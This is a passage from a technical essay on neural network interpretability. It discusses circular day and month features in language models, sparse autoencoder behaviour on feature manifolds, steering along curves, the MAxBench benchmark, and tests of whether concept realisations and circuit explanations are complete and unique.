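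The *ε-mixture index* measures how much of the feature fits into a thin, flat slice:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]).

The maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. In two dimensions, the index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow strip whose width is proportional to the points' typical distance from its centre line. A high value suggests a mixture. With ε = 0.1, Engels and colleagues measured 64% for an artificial mixture and 18% for an artificial irreducible feature. For points spread evenly around a perfect circle, the index is about 22%.

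If the seven days are exact points on a circle, the best strip contains two of them, or 29% of the probability. Taken literally, the formula for a mixture includes this case, because a line through two of the points contains the same share. Whether the days form an irreducible feature therefore depends partly on whether the model also uses states between them.

Noise can also make the mixture index misleading. In the earlier two-neuron example, with groups at (3, 0) and (0, 3), the index would be 70% without noise but falls to about 14% with it, lower than for a perfect circle. The separability index still works here because, after a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate shows which group a point belongs to and the other contains only independent noise. This is a reason to compute both indices.

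Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information at 1,000 rotation angles and find the best strip by gradient descent. Their procedures handle only two dimensions at a time, so for features with more dimensions they average the results over pairs of principal components. This could miss structure that needs three or more dimensions.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by clustering the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder vectors. They expected an autoencoder to represent an irreducible feature with many latents that point in similar directions. For each cluster, they set all latents outside it to zero, reconstructed the activations that used at least one latent in the cluster, and plotted the result with PCA.

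In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500. Three clusters contained circles: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. The indices are useful for finding good candidates, but several clusters without an obvious interpretation scored higher.

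In Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, they inspected roughly 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and again found irreducible features for the days and months, but no other clear examples. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them.

The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest the whole feature is better described as a cone.

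Some of Mistral's activations also lie between those for the named days and months. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay further towards Sunday on the circle, and the late version further towards Tuesday. This supports treating the circle as a continuous feature, though most ordinary mentions of a day cluster at seven points.

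### Do the models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on days | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 small has both circles but did no better than guessing, so a circle in a model's activations is not enough to show that the model can use it for arithmetic.

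In the two larger models, the researchers intervened on the token for the starting day or month. They reduced that token's activation to five principal components and trained a linear probe to predict the day's place on a circle from them, (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To change Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. They then subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score.

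In the early layers of both models, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

Intervening in the plane of the autoencoder's circle also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave an average difference of −2.01 (negative values mean that the model preferred the new answer), compared with −2.58 for a plane trained on the task's own prompts. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the trained plane gave 0.03. The autoencoder's plane seems to capture something stable across layers, while the trained plane fitted layer 8 too closely.

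They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the model uses the plane's two dimensions together.

These experiments show that changing the circle is enough to change the answer, but not that the circle is the only way the model represents the starting day. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because a backup circuit might otherwise use it. An analyst could look for a second representation by removing the circle's plane, leaving everything else at its normal value, and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

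Mistral also represents the answer to each problem as a circle, but PCA alone did not reveal it. Engels and colleagues found it at layer 25 after using regression to subtract what the starting day and the number of days could explain. Removing other known variables can reveal a circle that a plot doesn't show, so it is worth trying before concluding that there isn't one.

### What a list of points leaves out

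Suppose an analyst describes a circle of radius 1 by k evenly spaced points. The worst case is a state halfway between two points. Its angle differs from the nearest point's by π/k, so its straight-line distance from that point is

2 sin(π/2k).

If a circle is represented by a list of n evenly spaced points, a state on the circle can be up to π/n radians from the nearest point. This maximum error is 0.45 for 7 points, 0.16 for 20 and 0.03 for 100. An error below 0.01 requires at least 315 points. Two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), describe every state on the circle exactly, where θ is the state's angle.

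If a model used only the seven named days, a list of seven points would have no error of this kind. But neither that list nor an OR with seven children would represent the order of the days, which the model needs to compute that two days from Monday is Wednesday.

Clustering a continuous circle gives arbitrary groups. K-means can divide it into seven equal arcs, but rotating all the boundaries by the same angle gives an equally good solution. The average silhouette score for seven equal arcs of an evenly filled circle is about 0.51, which looks like moderately good evidence for clusters even though the data has no gaps. Repeating the clustering with different starting centres would show that the boundaries are arbitrary. But if the activations clump at the seven days of the week, the clusters will be stable, and only plotting their centres or testing intermediate inputs will reveal the circle.

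The intervention tests for latents can also give a confusing result. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has one latent for each day. Removing the Monday latent's direction from every activation moves Monday to the centre and squeezes the other days onto a line. Tuesday and Wednesday, which were 0.87 apart, are now only 0.19 apart, but Wednesday and Saturday remain almost as far apart as before. Partial damage to many latents is therefore a sign that they share a feature of two or more dimensions. Removing the whole plane that contains the circle should eliminate what all of them represent.

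### How latents multiply on a curve

A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values lie along a curve or surface, such as a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Adding latents let each one cover a shorter arc and fire on fewer points, which lowered the training loss slightly. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents. This resembles the splitting described earlier, but no division of the circle, whether into seven arcs or 24, is more correct than another.

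It could also leave fewer latents for other features. In their mathematical model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, extra latents go mainly to common manifolds, and the number of features found by a dictionary of N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

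Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders didn't tile the surface. The circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in radius, which suggests that real features may behave this way.

Later evidence from a language model shows that curved features do spread over many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents, about as many as the curve's subspace has dimensions, represents the whole curve. In *shattering*, separate latents cover separate pieces of the curve. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group is enough to represent the curve.

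Researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. On average, reconstruction of a concept kept improving as they added latents well beyond the dimension of its subspace, so they classify current autoencoders as diluting. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone reading the latents individually might list "ends in 7" and "the 1980s" as alternative ways the model represents a year, although its activations for years form a smooth curve.

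Bhalla and colleagues also point out that a curve can be tiled equally well in many ways, so latents may change between training runs even when the feature does not. This makes the seed test described earlier less reliable for ruling out individual latents.

They group latents by whether they fire together, using an *Ising model*, which comes from physics. With s = 1 for an active latent and s = −1 for an inactive one, the model is

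p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. Captured features produce mostly positive links, while shattered ones produce strong negative links because, for example, a latent for Monday stays inactive when the latent for Thursday fires. Both kinds of link help identify the group. For nine latents from three known manifolds, this method separated the groups more clearly than decoder vector similarity did.

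That result seems to conflict with the work of Engels and colleagues, who used decoder similarity to find the circles. The number of latents may explain the difference. If seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral. With three directions, the similarity is −0.5. Bhalla and colleagues compared only three latents per manifold, so clustering by direction may work only when a dictionary has many latents for each circle.

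It can be useful to describe a concept both in latents and as a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in a line on a curve, and families of latents divide that curve into pieces. The latents make the count easier to detect, but attention heads estimate the distance to the end of the line by twisting the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues checked their account with causal interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

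### Steering along a curve

Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off the curve on which a concept's values lie. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and 0.78 from the circle. Even if the model used only the angle, Tuesday or Wednesday would be the nearest day for just 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the path along the circle.

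Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested both kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and fitted another curve to the model's normal output probabilities. They then steered between every pair of answers, along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs.

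| Task | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average and moved the probability from one day to the next in order. Straight-line steering often made the probability jump between non-neighbouring days, and near the midpoint it sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any single day.

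Some of this advantage follows from the design. The curve passes close to the averages for the days in between, so steering along it passes through states already known to produce those days. Short straight steps from each day to the next might do nearly as well, because on a unit circle they stay within 0.10 of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues saw smooth changes in the output when they steered from one value to a nearby one. For steering, an ordered list of seven points may therefore be an adequate substitute for the circle.

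A second experiment provides evidence without following the fitted activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of normal outputs. When the concept was days, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker when the concept was ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

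*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicted distributions over numbers. The aim was to move a language model's prediction from a normal distribution centred on 300 to one centred on 500 with the same spread. Straight-line steering reached the right mean but made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curve largely preserved its shape.

The definition of reducibility can also miss the parts of a feature that lies on a curved surface. Wurgaft and colleagues gave models sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and the activations came to form a curved sheet that resembled the grid. By moving along the sheet, they could change the row while keeping the column nearly fixed, and vice versa. Row and column therefore behave like separate parts. But the definition from Engels and colleagues allows only rotations and shifts, which may not separate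 two coordinates that run along a curved surface. A feature that their tests classify as irreducible may still have parts that an analyst can describe separately using suitable curved coordinates.

### Concepts that move with context

A concept's activation also changes with the words around it, which can make one representation look like several. Hu, Niu and Varma measured this change in 23 language models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that emphasised, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they recorded how far and in what direction its activation moved.

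The first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements, so Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. The movements still had much in common. The typical angle between a word's movement and the average movement was roughly 38 to 50 degrees, much less than the 90 degrees expected of random directions. Context seems to add a shared shift and a large shift specific to each word. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones did, so the word-specific shift was not random.

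Subtracting the average activation of the matched controls described earlier removes the shift they share with the concept inputs, but not the part specific to the concept. If "dog" has one cluster in sentences about categories and another in sentences about feelings, the clusters may remain separate after the subtraction even though the model has a single representation of "dog" that shifts with context. The analyst can check this by testing intermediate contexts. If their activations fill the gap between the clusters, one region describes the concept better than two realisations.

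Steering the same concept on different inputs can also give inconsistent results when the concept has only one realisation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that each concept has a fixed direction but that these directions overlap. For a given input, they draw an axis from its activation to one that expresses the target concept. The difference between the two activations is the sum of contributions from several concepts, and the components of these contributions perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

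A steering vector estimated from other inputs will usually deviate from this axis. Suppose the target concept has the direction (0.8, 0.6), another concept has the direction (0.8, −0.6), and the ideal step contains one unit of each, which makes it (1.6, 0). The vectors (1.6, 0.3) and (1.6, −0.3) are equally close to the ideal step, but the first contains 1.25 units of the target concept and 0.75 of the other, while the second has these amounts reversed.

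With more dimensions, Gao and colleagues summarise these deviations in a plane perpendicular to the axis, which gives a cylinder. Steering works easily in sectors of the plane where the target concept dominates, and late or not at all in others. They argue that an analyst can estimate the size of the deviation but not its sector, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference between activations.

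The cylinder describes how steering works around one input, unlike the circle of days, which is a shape that the activations form. The cancellation is true by definition, because the parts of any sum cancel in the directions perpendicular to their total. That the sectors predict which inputs respond does need evidence, and Gao and colleagues report consistent support from experiments with 100 concepts and several models and steering methods. If they are right, a steering vector that fails on some inputs is weak evidence for another realisation, because overlap with other concepts could cause the same failures.

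### In what sense these features are linear

Engels and colleagues describe the *linear representation hypothesis* as two claims, that every feature lies along a single line in activation space and that each activation is a sum of a few features. The circles contradict only the first. Engels and colleagues replace it with the claim that activations are sums of irreducible features, each of which may have several dimensions.

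They add that their circles are still linear in a broader sense, because each circle lies in a flat subspace. They credit this distinction to a debate over an earlier version of their paper. The debate included an informal note by the researcher Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). This broader linearity is useful in practice because a linear probe with two outputs can read a day's position on the circle, and subtracting two coordinates removes that information.

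Critics worry that this defence makes the hypothesis too easy to satisfy. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* is an essay on the idea that directions account for everything a model does, and one commenter warns that a vaguer definition of "feature" could protect that idea from counterexamples. The warning has some force. Any seven points fit into a flat subspace of at most six dimensions, so saying that the seven days lie in some flat subspace tells us very little. The stronger finding is that two dimensions are enough to control the model's answer.

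An analyst should therefore report how many dimensions a feature occupies and what shape it takes within them, not just call it linear. For an AND/OR graph, the narrow sense of "linear" matters more, because a node with only an on/off state or a single strength can't represent a position on a circle.

### Polytopes as an alternative unit

In 2022, before most of this work, Black and colleagues proposed interpreting networks through *polytopes*, which are regions with flat sides. In a network with ReLU neurons, each polytope contains all the activations that produce the same on/off configuration of neurons in the later layers, and its sides are the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. Chang and colleagues later grouped inputs by these configurations.

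The proposal addresses a weakness of directions. The same direction can have different effects at different strengths, because moving further along it can switch neurons on or off in later layers. According to Engels and colleagues, Black and colleagues suggested that a linear description is valid in regions with few polytope boundaries.

Polytopes do not solve the problem of the circle, however. The boundary of one neuron in the next layer crosses a circle at most twice, so 1,000 neurons can cut it into as many as 2,000 arcs. The cuts depend on the later weights and need not match the days. Even an untrained network has polytopes, so an analyst still has to decide which of them belong together, and must again choose between a list of groups and a continuous shape. The division is also exact only for ReLU and similar functions, whereas GPT-2 and Llama use smooth functions with no sharp boundary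 between on and off.

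## Testing whether the list of realisations is complete and unique

Even after the analyst has checked that the concept splits into parts and has listed its realisations, the list may omit a realisation or contain a false one. To look for these errors, the analyst tries the list on new examples, removes the realisations, swaps them for each other, repeats the analysis and reports what is left over. A list that passes all of these tests may still not be unique, because a different list may fit the network equally well.

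### Held-out examples

The analyst sets aside some examples of the concept before building the list, then checks whether each one matches a listed realisation. If the realisations are clusters, an example could count as a match when its distance from a cluster's centre is within the range that contains 95% of that cluster's members. Without such a limit, every example would match its nearest cluster. About 5% of the examples that belong to a listed cluster will still fall outside the limit, so only a higher failure rate is evidence against the list. Failures that resemble each other suggest a missing realisation, while scattered failures are more likely to be noise.

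Holding out examples at random is a lenient test because the held-out examples resemble the ones that remain. A stricter test is to hold out a whole kind of example, such as all drawings, and test the list on those. A list that passes the random test but fails the stricter one fits the analyst's examples better than the concept itself.

A rare realisation can also be missing from the held-out examples by chance. One that handles 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 random examples.

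### MAxBench

MAxBench, which Appapogu and colleagues published in September 2026, measures coverage through the text a model writes. Its six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For animals, the dataset has 30 examples in six categories, such as mammals and reptiles, and GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in each animal's name. Each method uses only part of this data. For the four concepts with categories, five versions of the dataset leave out a whole category and five leave out random entries from every category.

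Most of the methods produce a flat subspace with an offset b and a few directions, the columns of a matrix L. To test one, the researchers draw random points

p = Lz + b,

where z is Gaussian noise, and replace the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αp while the model answers an unrelated prompt. The strength α shrinks as the answer gets longer. With five test prompts and 30 points for each, every candidate produces 150 texts.

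A language model then gives each text three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, fluency and following the instruction. A fourth score, diversity, also runs from 0 to 2 but covers all the texts together. It is the sum of two entropies, each scaled to a maximum of 1, that measure how evenly the texts spread over individual animals and over categories. If every text mentioned a mammal, the category entropy would be 0. If the texts spread evenly over three of the six categories, it would be log 3 / log 6 ≈ 0.61, taking an even spread over all six as the maximum. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 give 1.14, compared with an ordinary average of 1.63.

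Of the ten methods, two find a single direction and five find a flat subspace with an offset. The other three use sparse autoencoder latents, one region of a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), or a fitted curve, which works only for ordered concepts. The table shows average scores without the curve, along with two baselines.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
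| Single directions (two methods) | 0.68–1.04 | 1.02–1.14 | 0.78–1.10 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| MFA, one region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Flat subspaces with an offset (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

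The five subspace methods score almost the same. In the smallest model, random points around the concept's average do nearly as well as a fitted subspace. They do badly in the other three models, so there the directions matter as well as the offset. Scores also vary a lot between concepts, with a standard deviation of almost 0.5 for the subspace methods in Llama.

Prompting does better than steering in the three larger models, mostly because the steered models often fail to mention the concept. In Gemma-3-27B, the best subspace method scored 1.34 for mentioning the concept and prompting scored 1.99, while their diversity scores were much closer, at 1.41 and 1.54.

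For the days of the week, a curve fitted through all seven scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, the best result in that model. When the researchers withheld some days, the curve scored 1.84, level with the best flat subspace. In Llama, the flat subspaces did better than the curve, scoring up to 1.81 against 1.71.

Appapogu and colleagues also counted instances that were missing from the data used to fit each representation. In Gemma-3-1B, factor analysis produced about 72 unseen animals and ReFT-r1, one of the single-direction methods, produced about 6. I would not rely on these counts, because a model already writing about animals can name one that the fitted subspace does not specifically represent. The scores also depend on a language model judge and on one layer per model.

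MAxBench covers the *values* of a concept, such as lions and sparrows for the concept "animal", not its realisations. If a network had two separate subspaces that could each represent every animal, a method that found only one of them could still get a perfect score. To find the other, the analyst has to remove the first.

### Removing one realisation, then all of them

To remove a realisation, the analyst replaces its contribution with that contribution's average over matched inputs that lack the concept. The working rule for separate realisations requires each one to carry the concept when the others are absent, so the most direct test is to remove all but one. A full set of tests for k realisations removes each one alone, keeps each one alone, and removes all of them, which takes 2k + 1 conditions. For ten realisations that is 21 conditions, compared with 1,023 for removing every possible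 combination.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Removing A affects only the inputs assigned to A | A handles those inputs without a backup |
| Removing A or B alone changes little, but removing both removes the concept | A and B can replace each other on the same inputs |
| Keeping only A preserves the concept on some inputs | A is sufficient for those inputs |
| Keeping only A preserves the concept nowhere | A is part of an AND, or a false entry |
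| The concept survives the removal of everything listed | The list is incomplete, or the removal was |
| An unrelated change of the same size does as much damage | The test disturbed the layer in general |

The fifth result shows that the list is incomplete. Testing a list of only the three name movers in GPT-2 small would give this result. The analyst then searches again with the listed parts still removed, as in the search for backup heads.

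The analyst should measure several behaviours that depend on the concept, because removing every realisation the network uses to name a grocery store might leave intact the ones it uses to answer questions about shopping.

### Swapping one realisation for another

Two states can both be necessary for a behaviour without representing the same thing. To test whether they have the same effect on later layers, the analyst can use an *interchange intervention*. The analyst runs the network on a source input and records the activation of a component, then runs the network on a base input with that component fixed at the recorded value.

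Suppose the base contains the concept in realisation A and the source contains it in realisation B. The analyst replaces A's contribution to the base with B's. If the output stays the same, A and B have the same effect on it through the later layers, though their effects on other outputs may differ. For example, swapping a left-facing dog head for a right-facing one might leave the label "dog" unchanged but alter an output that depends on which way the dog is facing.

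If the swap removes the concept, A or B may not belong on the list, or later layers may use B only together with other signals that the base input lacks. One control, swapping between two inputs that both use A, measures how much damage the procedure itself does. A second control inserts the state from an input without the concept, which should make the concept disappear. If it doesn't, the output doesn't depend on that state, and an unchanged output after the main swap is not evidence that A and B represent the same concept.

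The same intervention can test a whole description of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define *intervention interchange accuracy* (IIA) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the description's prediction. Two yes-or-no inputs give four bases and four sources, which makes 16 pairs. A hundred examples give 10,000 pairs, so analysts usually test a random sample.

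### Repeating the analysis

A real realisation should reappear with new examples, with new random seeds (as when sparse autoencoders are retrained) and with a different extraction method. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested new examples in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. In each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one message in each pair sounding pleased and the other annoyed. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups. For each split, they computed the difference in means within each group and took the cosine similarity of the two resulting directions. The average over 100 splits is the *split-half agreement*. They also trained a probe to tell pleased from annoyed messages at the same layer.

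The table gives the range over four language models, using the activation at the last token.

| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.967–1.000 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.767–0.867 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.625–0.742 |

In the smallest Gemma model, the two Yoruba directions were close to perpendicular on average, with an agreement of 0.101. The probe was still right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

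A direction can be unstable and still classify well. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the averages for pleased and annoyed messages lie 4 apart along one true direction. An analyst estimates that direction from 30 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages. The signal contributes 4² = 16 to the squared length of the estimate. Each pair's difference has a noise variance of 2 per dimension, so after averaging, noise contributes 1,000 × 2/30 ≈ 67. Two estimates from separate sets of 30 pairs share only the signal, so their expected cosine similarity is about 16/(16 + 67), or 0.19. Yet either estimate classifies new messages correctly about 81% of the time, because the noise in the estimate is unrelated to the noise in a new message and mostly averages out.

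The example has only one realisation, so the low agreement does not come from having several. With 300 pairs in each half, agreement rises to about 0.71 and accuracy to 95%. An analyst who finds low agreement should therefore collect more examples before drawing conclusions.

High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate probe for the concept either, because the direction may stably represent something else. In AfroLlama, one of the four models, averaging over all the tokens of Yoruba messages gave an agreement of 0.943 at layer 2, but the direction had a similarity of 0.997 with one that separates long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this similarity reached 0.15, which left none in this case.

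Comparing random halves can also miss separate realisations. In the earlier two-neuron example, every large random half contains roughly the same mixture of the two groups, so the halves give almost the same direction, even though neither group lies along it. It is more useful to compute one direction for each candidate realisation and test whether the directions differ by more than sampling error.

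Said and colleagues made a comparison of this kind between messages by native writers and translated ones. From the split-half agreements r₁ and r₂ within the two sources, they estimated the similarity to expect if both shared one underlying direction,

√(g(r₁) g(r₂)), where g(r) = 2r/(1 + r).

In AfroLlama's Yoruba data, the agreements were 0.329 for native messages and 0.487 for machine translations, which gives an expected similarity of 0.570. The observed similarity was 0.158, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.217 to 0.606. The two sources therefore seem to give different directions. However, Said and colleagues warn that the formula's assumptions may not hold for these activations, and the machine translations were made from different English sentences. The gap alone therefore isn't evidence of two realisations of sentiment.

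Differences in means agreed better across halves than probe weights did in all 23 comparisons. For English in the smallest Gemma model, for example, agreement was 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights. If a realisation disappears when the analyst switches from one method to the other, the reason may be that one method is less stable.

### Reporting what remains

Some of the concept will usually remain unexplained, and the analyst should say how much. Suppose a model recognises grocery stores with 95% accuracy, guessing would give 50%, and removing every listed realisation lowers accuracy to 60%. The model then keeps 10 of its original 45 percentage points above chance, or 22%. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand the main mechanisms, but not to someone who wants to delete the concept.

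The report should also give the share of held-out examples that matched nothing, the accuracy when only the listed realisations remain, and the kinds of input, layers and behaviours that the analyst didn't test. If the list came from a sparse autoencoder, the report should include the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

A list of realisations can be complete without being unique, because several descriptions can each account for everything the analyst measured. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. To explain the network, an analyst has to identify which logic gates it uses and where they are.

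They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they tested every subgraph of the network by deleting everything else, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed all the ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. Second, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

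| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of gate labellings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Total explanations from circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect matches, so even IIA couldn't tell which of them the network uses.

A simpler XOR network shows one source of the surplus. It has two hidden neurons,

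h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The first neuron is on when either input is 1, so we can label it OR, and the second we can label AND. The output is 1 when OR is true and AND is false. But "OR and not AND" and "exactly one of OR and AND" both fit this. They differ only if AND is true while OR is false, and no input produces that combination. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings for one circuit in another network, and some of them differ in just this way.

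Swapping an activation between runs can distinguish the two labels. Inserting h₁ from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) makes h₁ 0 and h₂ 1. The output should then be 0 if "OR and not AND" is the right label, and 1 if "exactly one" is. The network gives −2, which is below any sensible threshold for "true", so "OR and not AND" is the better label. Similar tests might rule out some of the 45,543 explanations. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect, since the search kept every subgraph that worked.

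When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. These counts leave out networks for which the search found nothing. They are also too low for the larger networks, because the search skipped the densest circuits. The circuit search never found exactly one explanation for a network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

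It is hard to say how far this extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were again only three neurons wide. A language model learns far more tasks than it has layers. Those tasks might restrict the explanations as the extra gates did, but nobody can enumerate the model's circuits to check.

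### Whether uniqueness matters

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute involving this view. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, and that the resulting explanation then misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by replying that its explanations could still be used to predict and control the model.

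On the pragmatic view, a list of realisations must be complete but need not be unique. A list that omits a realisation is inadequate for control, because removing only the listed realisations would not fully remove the concept. Two complete lists that divide the same neurons differently may be equally useful.

Others want an explanation to describe what the network really does, and they find the existing criteria too weak. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter rules from the theory of *causal abstraction*, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also mention a framework from Vilas and colleagues that requires several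 independent kinds of evidence.

Even so, we may never be able to narrow the explanations down to one. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. I think the stricter rules are worth applying even if they never leave a single explanation, because we also catch a backup missing from the list by having to justify every exclusion.

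### Comparing families of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead compare interpretations by the networks that implement them, since one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. They call all the networks that implement an interpretation its family, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if their families are the same. Méloux and colleagues found interpretations whose families share a network, but those families may still differ in their other members.

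The distance between two families is the largest distance from any member of either family to the nearest member of the other. This distance depends on how much detail the interpretations include. For example, "the network produces its output" fits every network with the right outputs, so at that level of detail all such networks are equivalent.

Nobody can list a whole family, so Sun and Toneva sample from it. They take a model, find the components that don't matter for the task, and alter them to make variants that should share its interpretation. Then they ask whether the model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of a second model, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. They repeat the question with the two models' roles reversed. If s is the number of times the model's own variant was closer over n such rounds,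 the score, called *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. If the two are equally likely to be closer, s is about n and the score is near 1, which suggests a shared interpretation.

They tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so it also reflected how similar the solutions were.

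On the Mary-and-John task, earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

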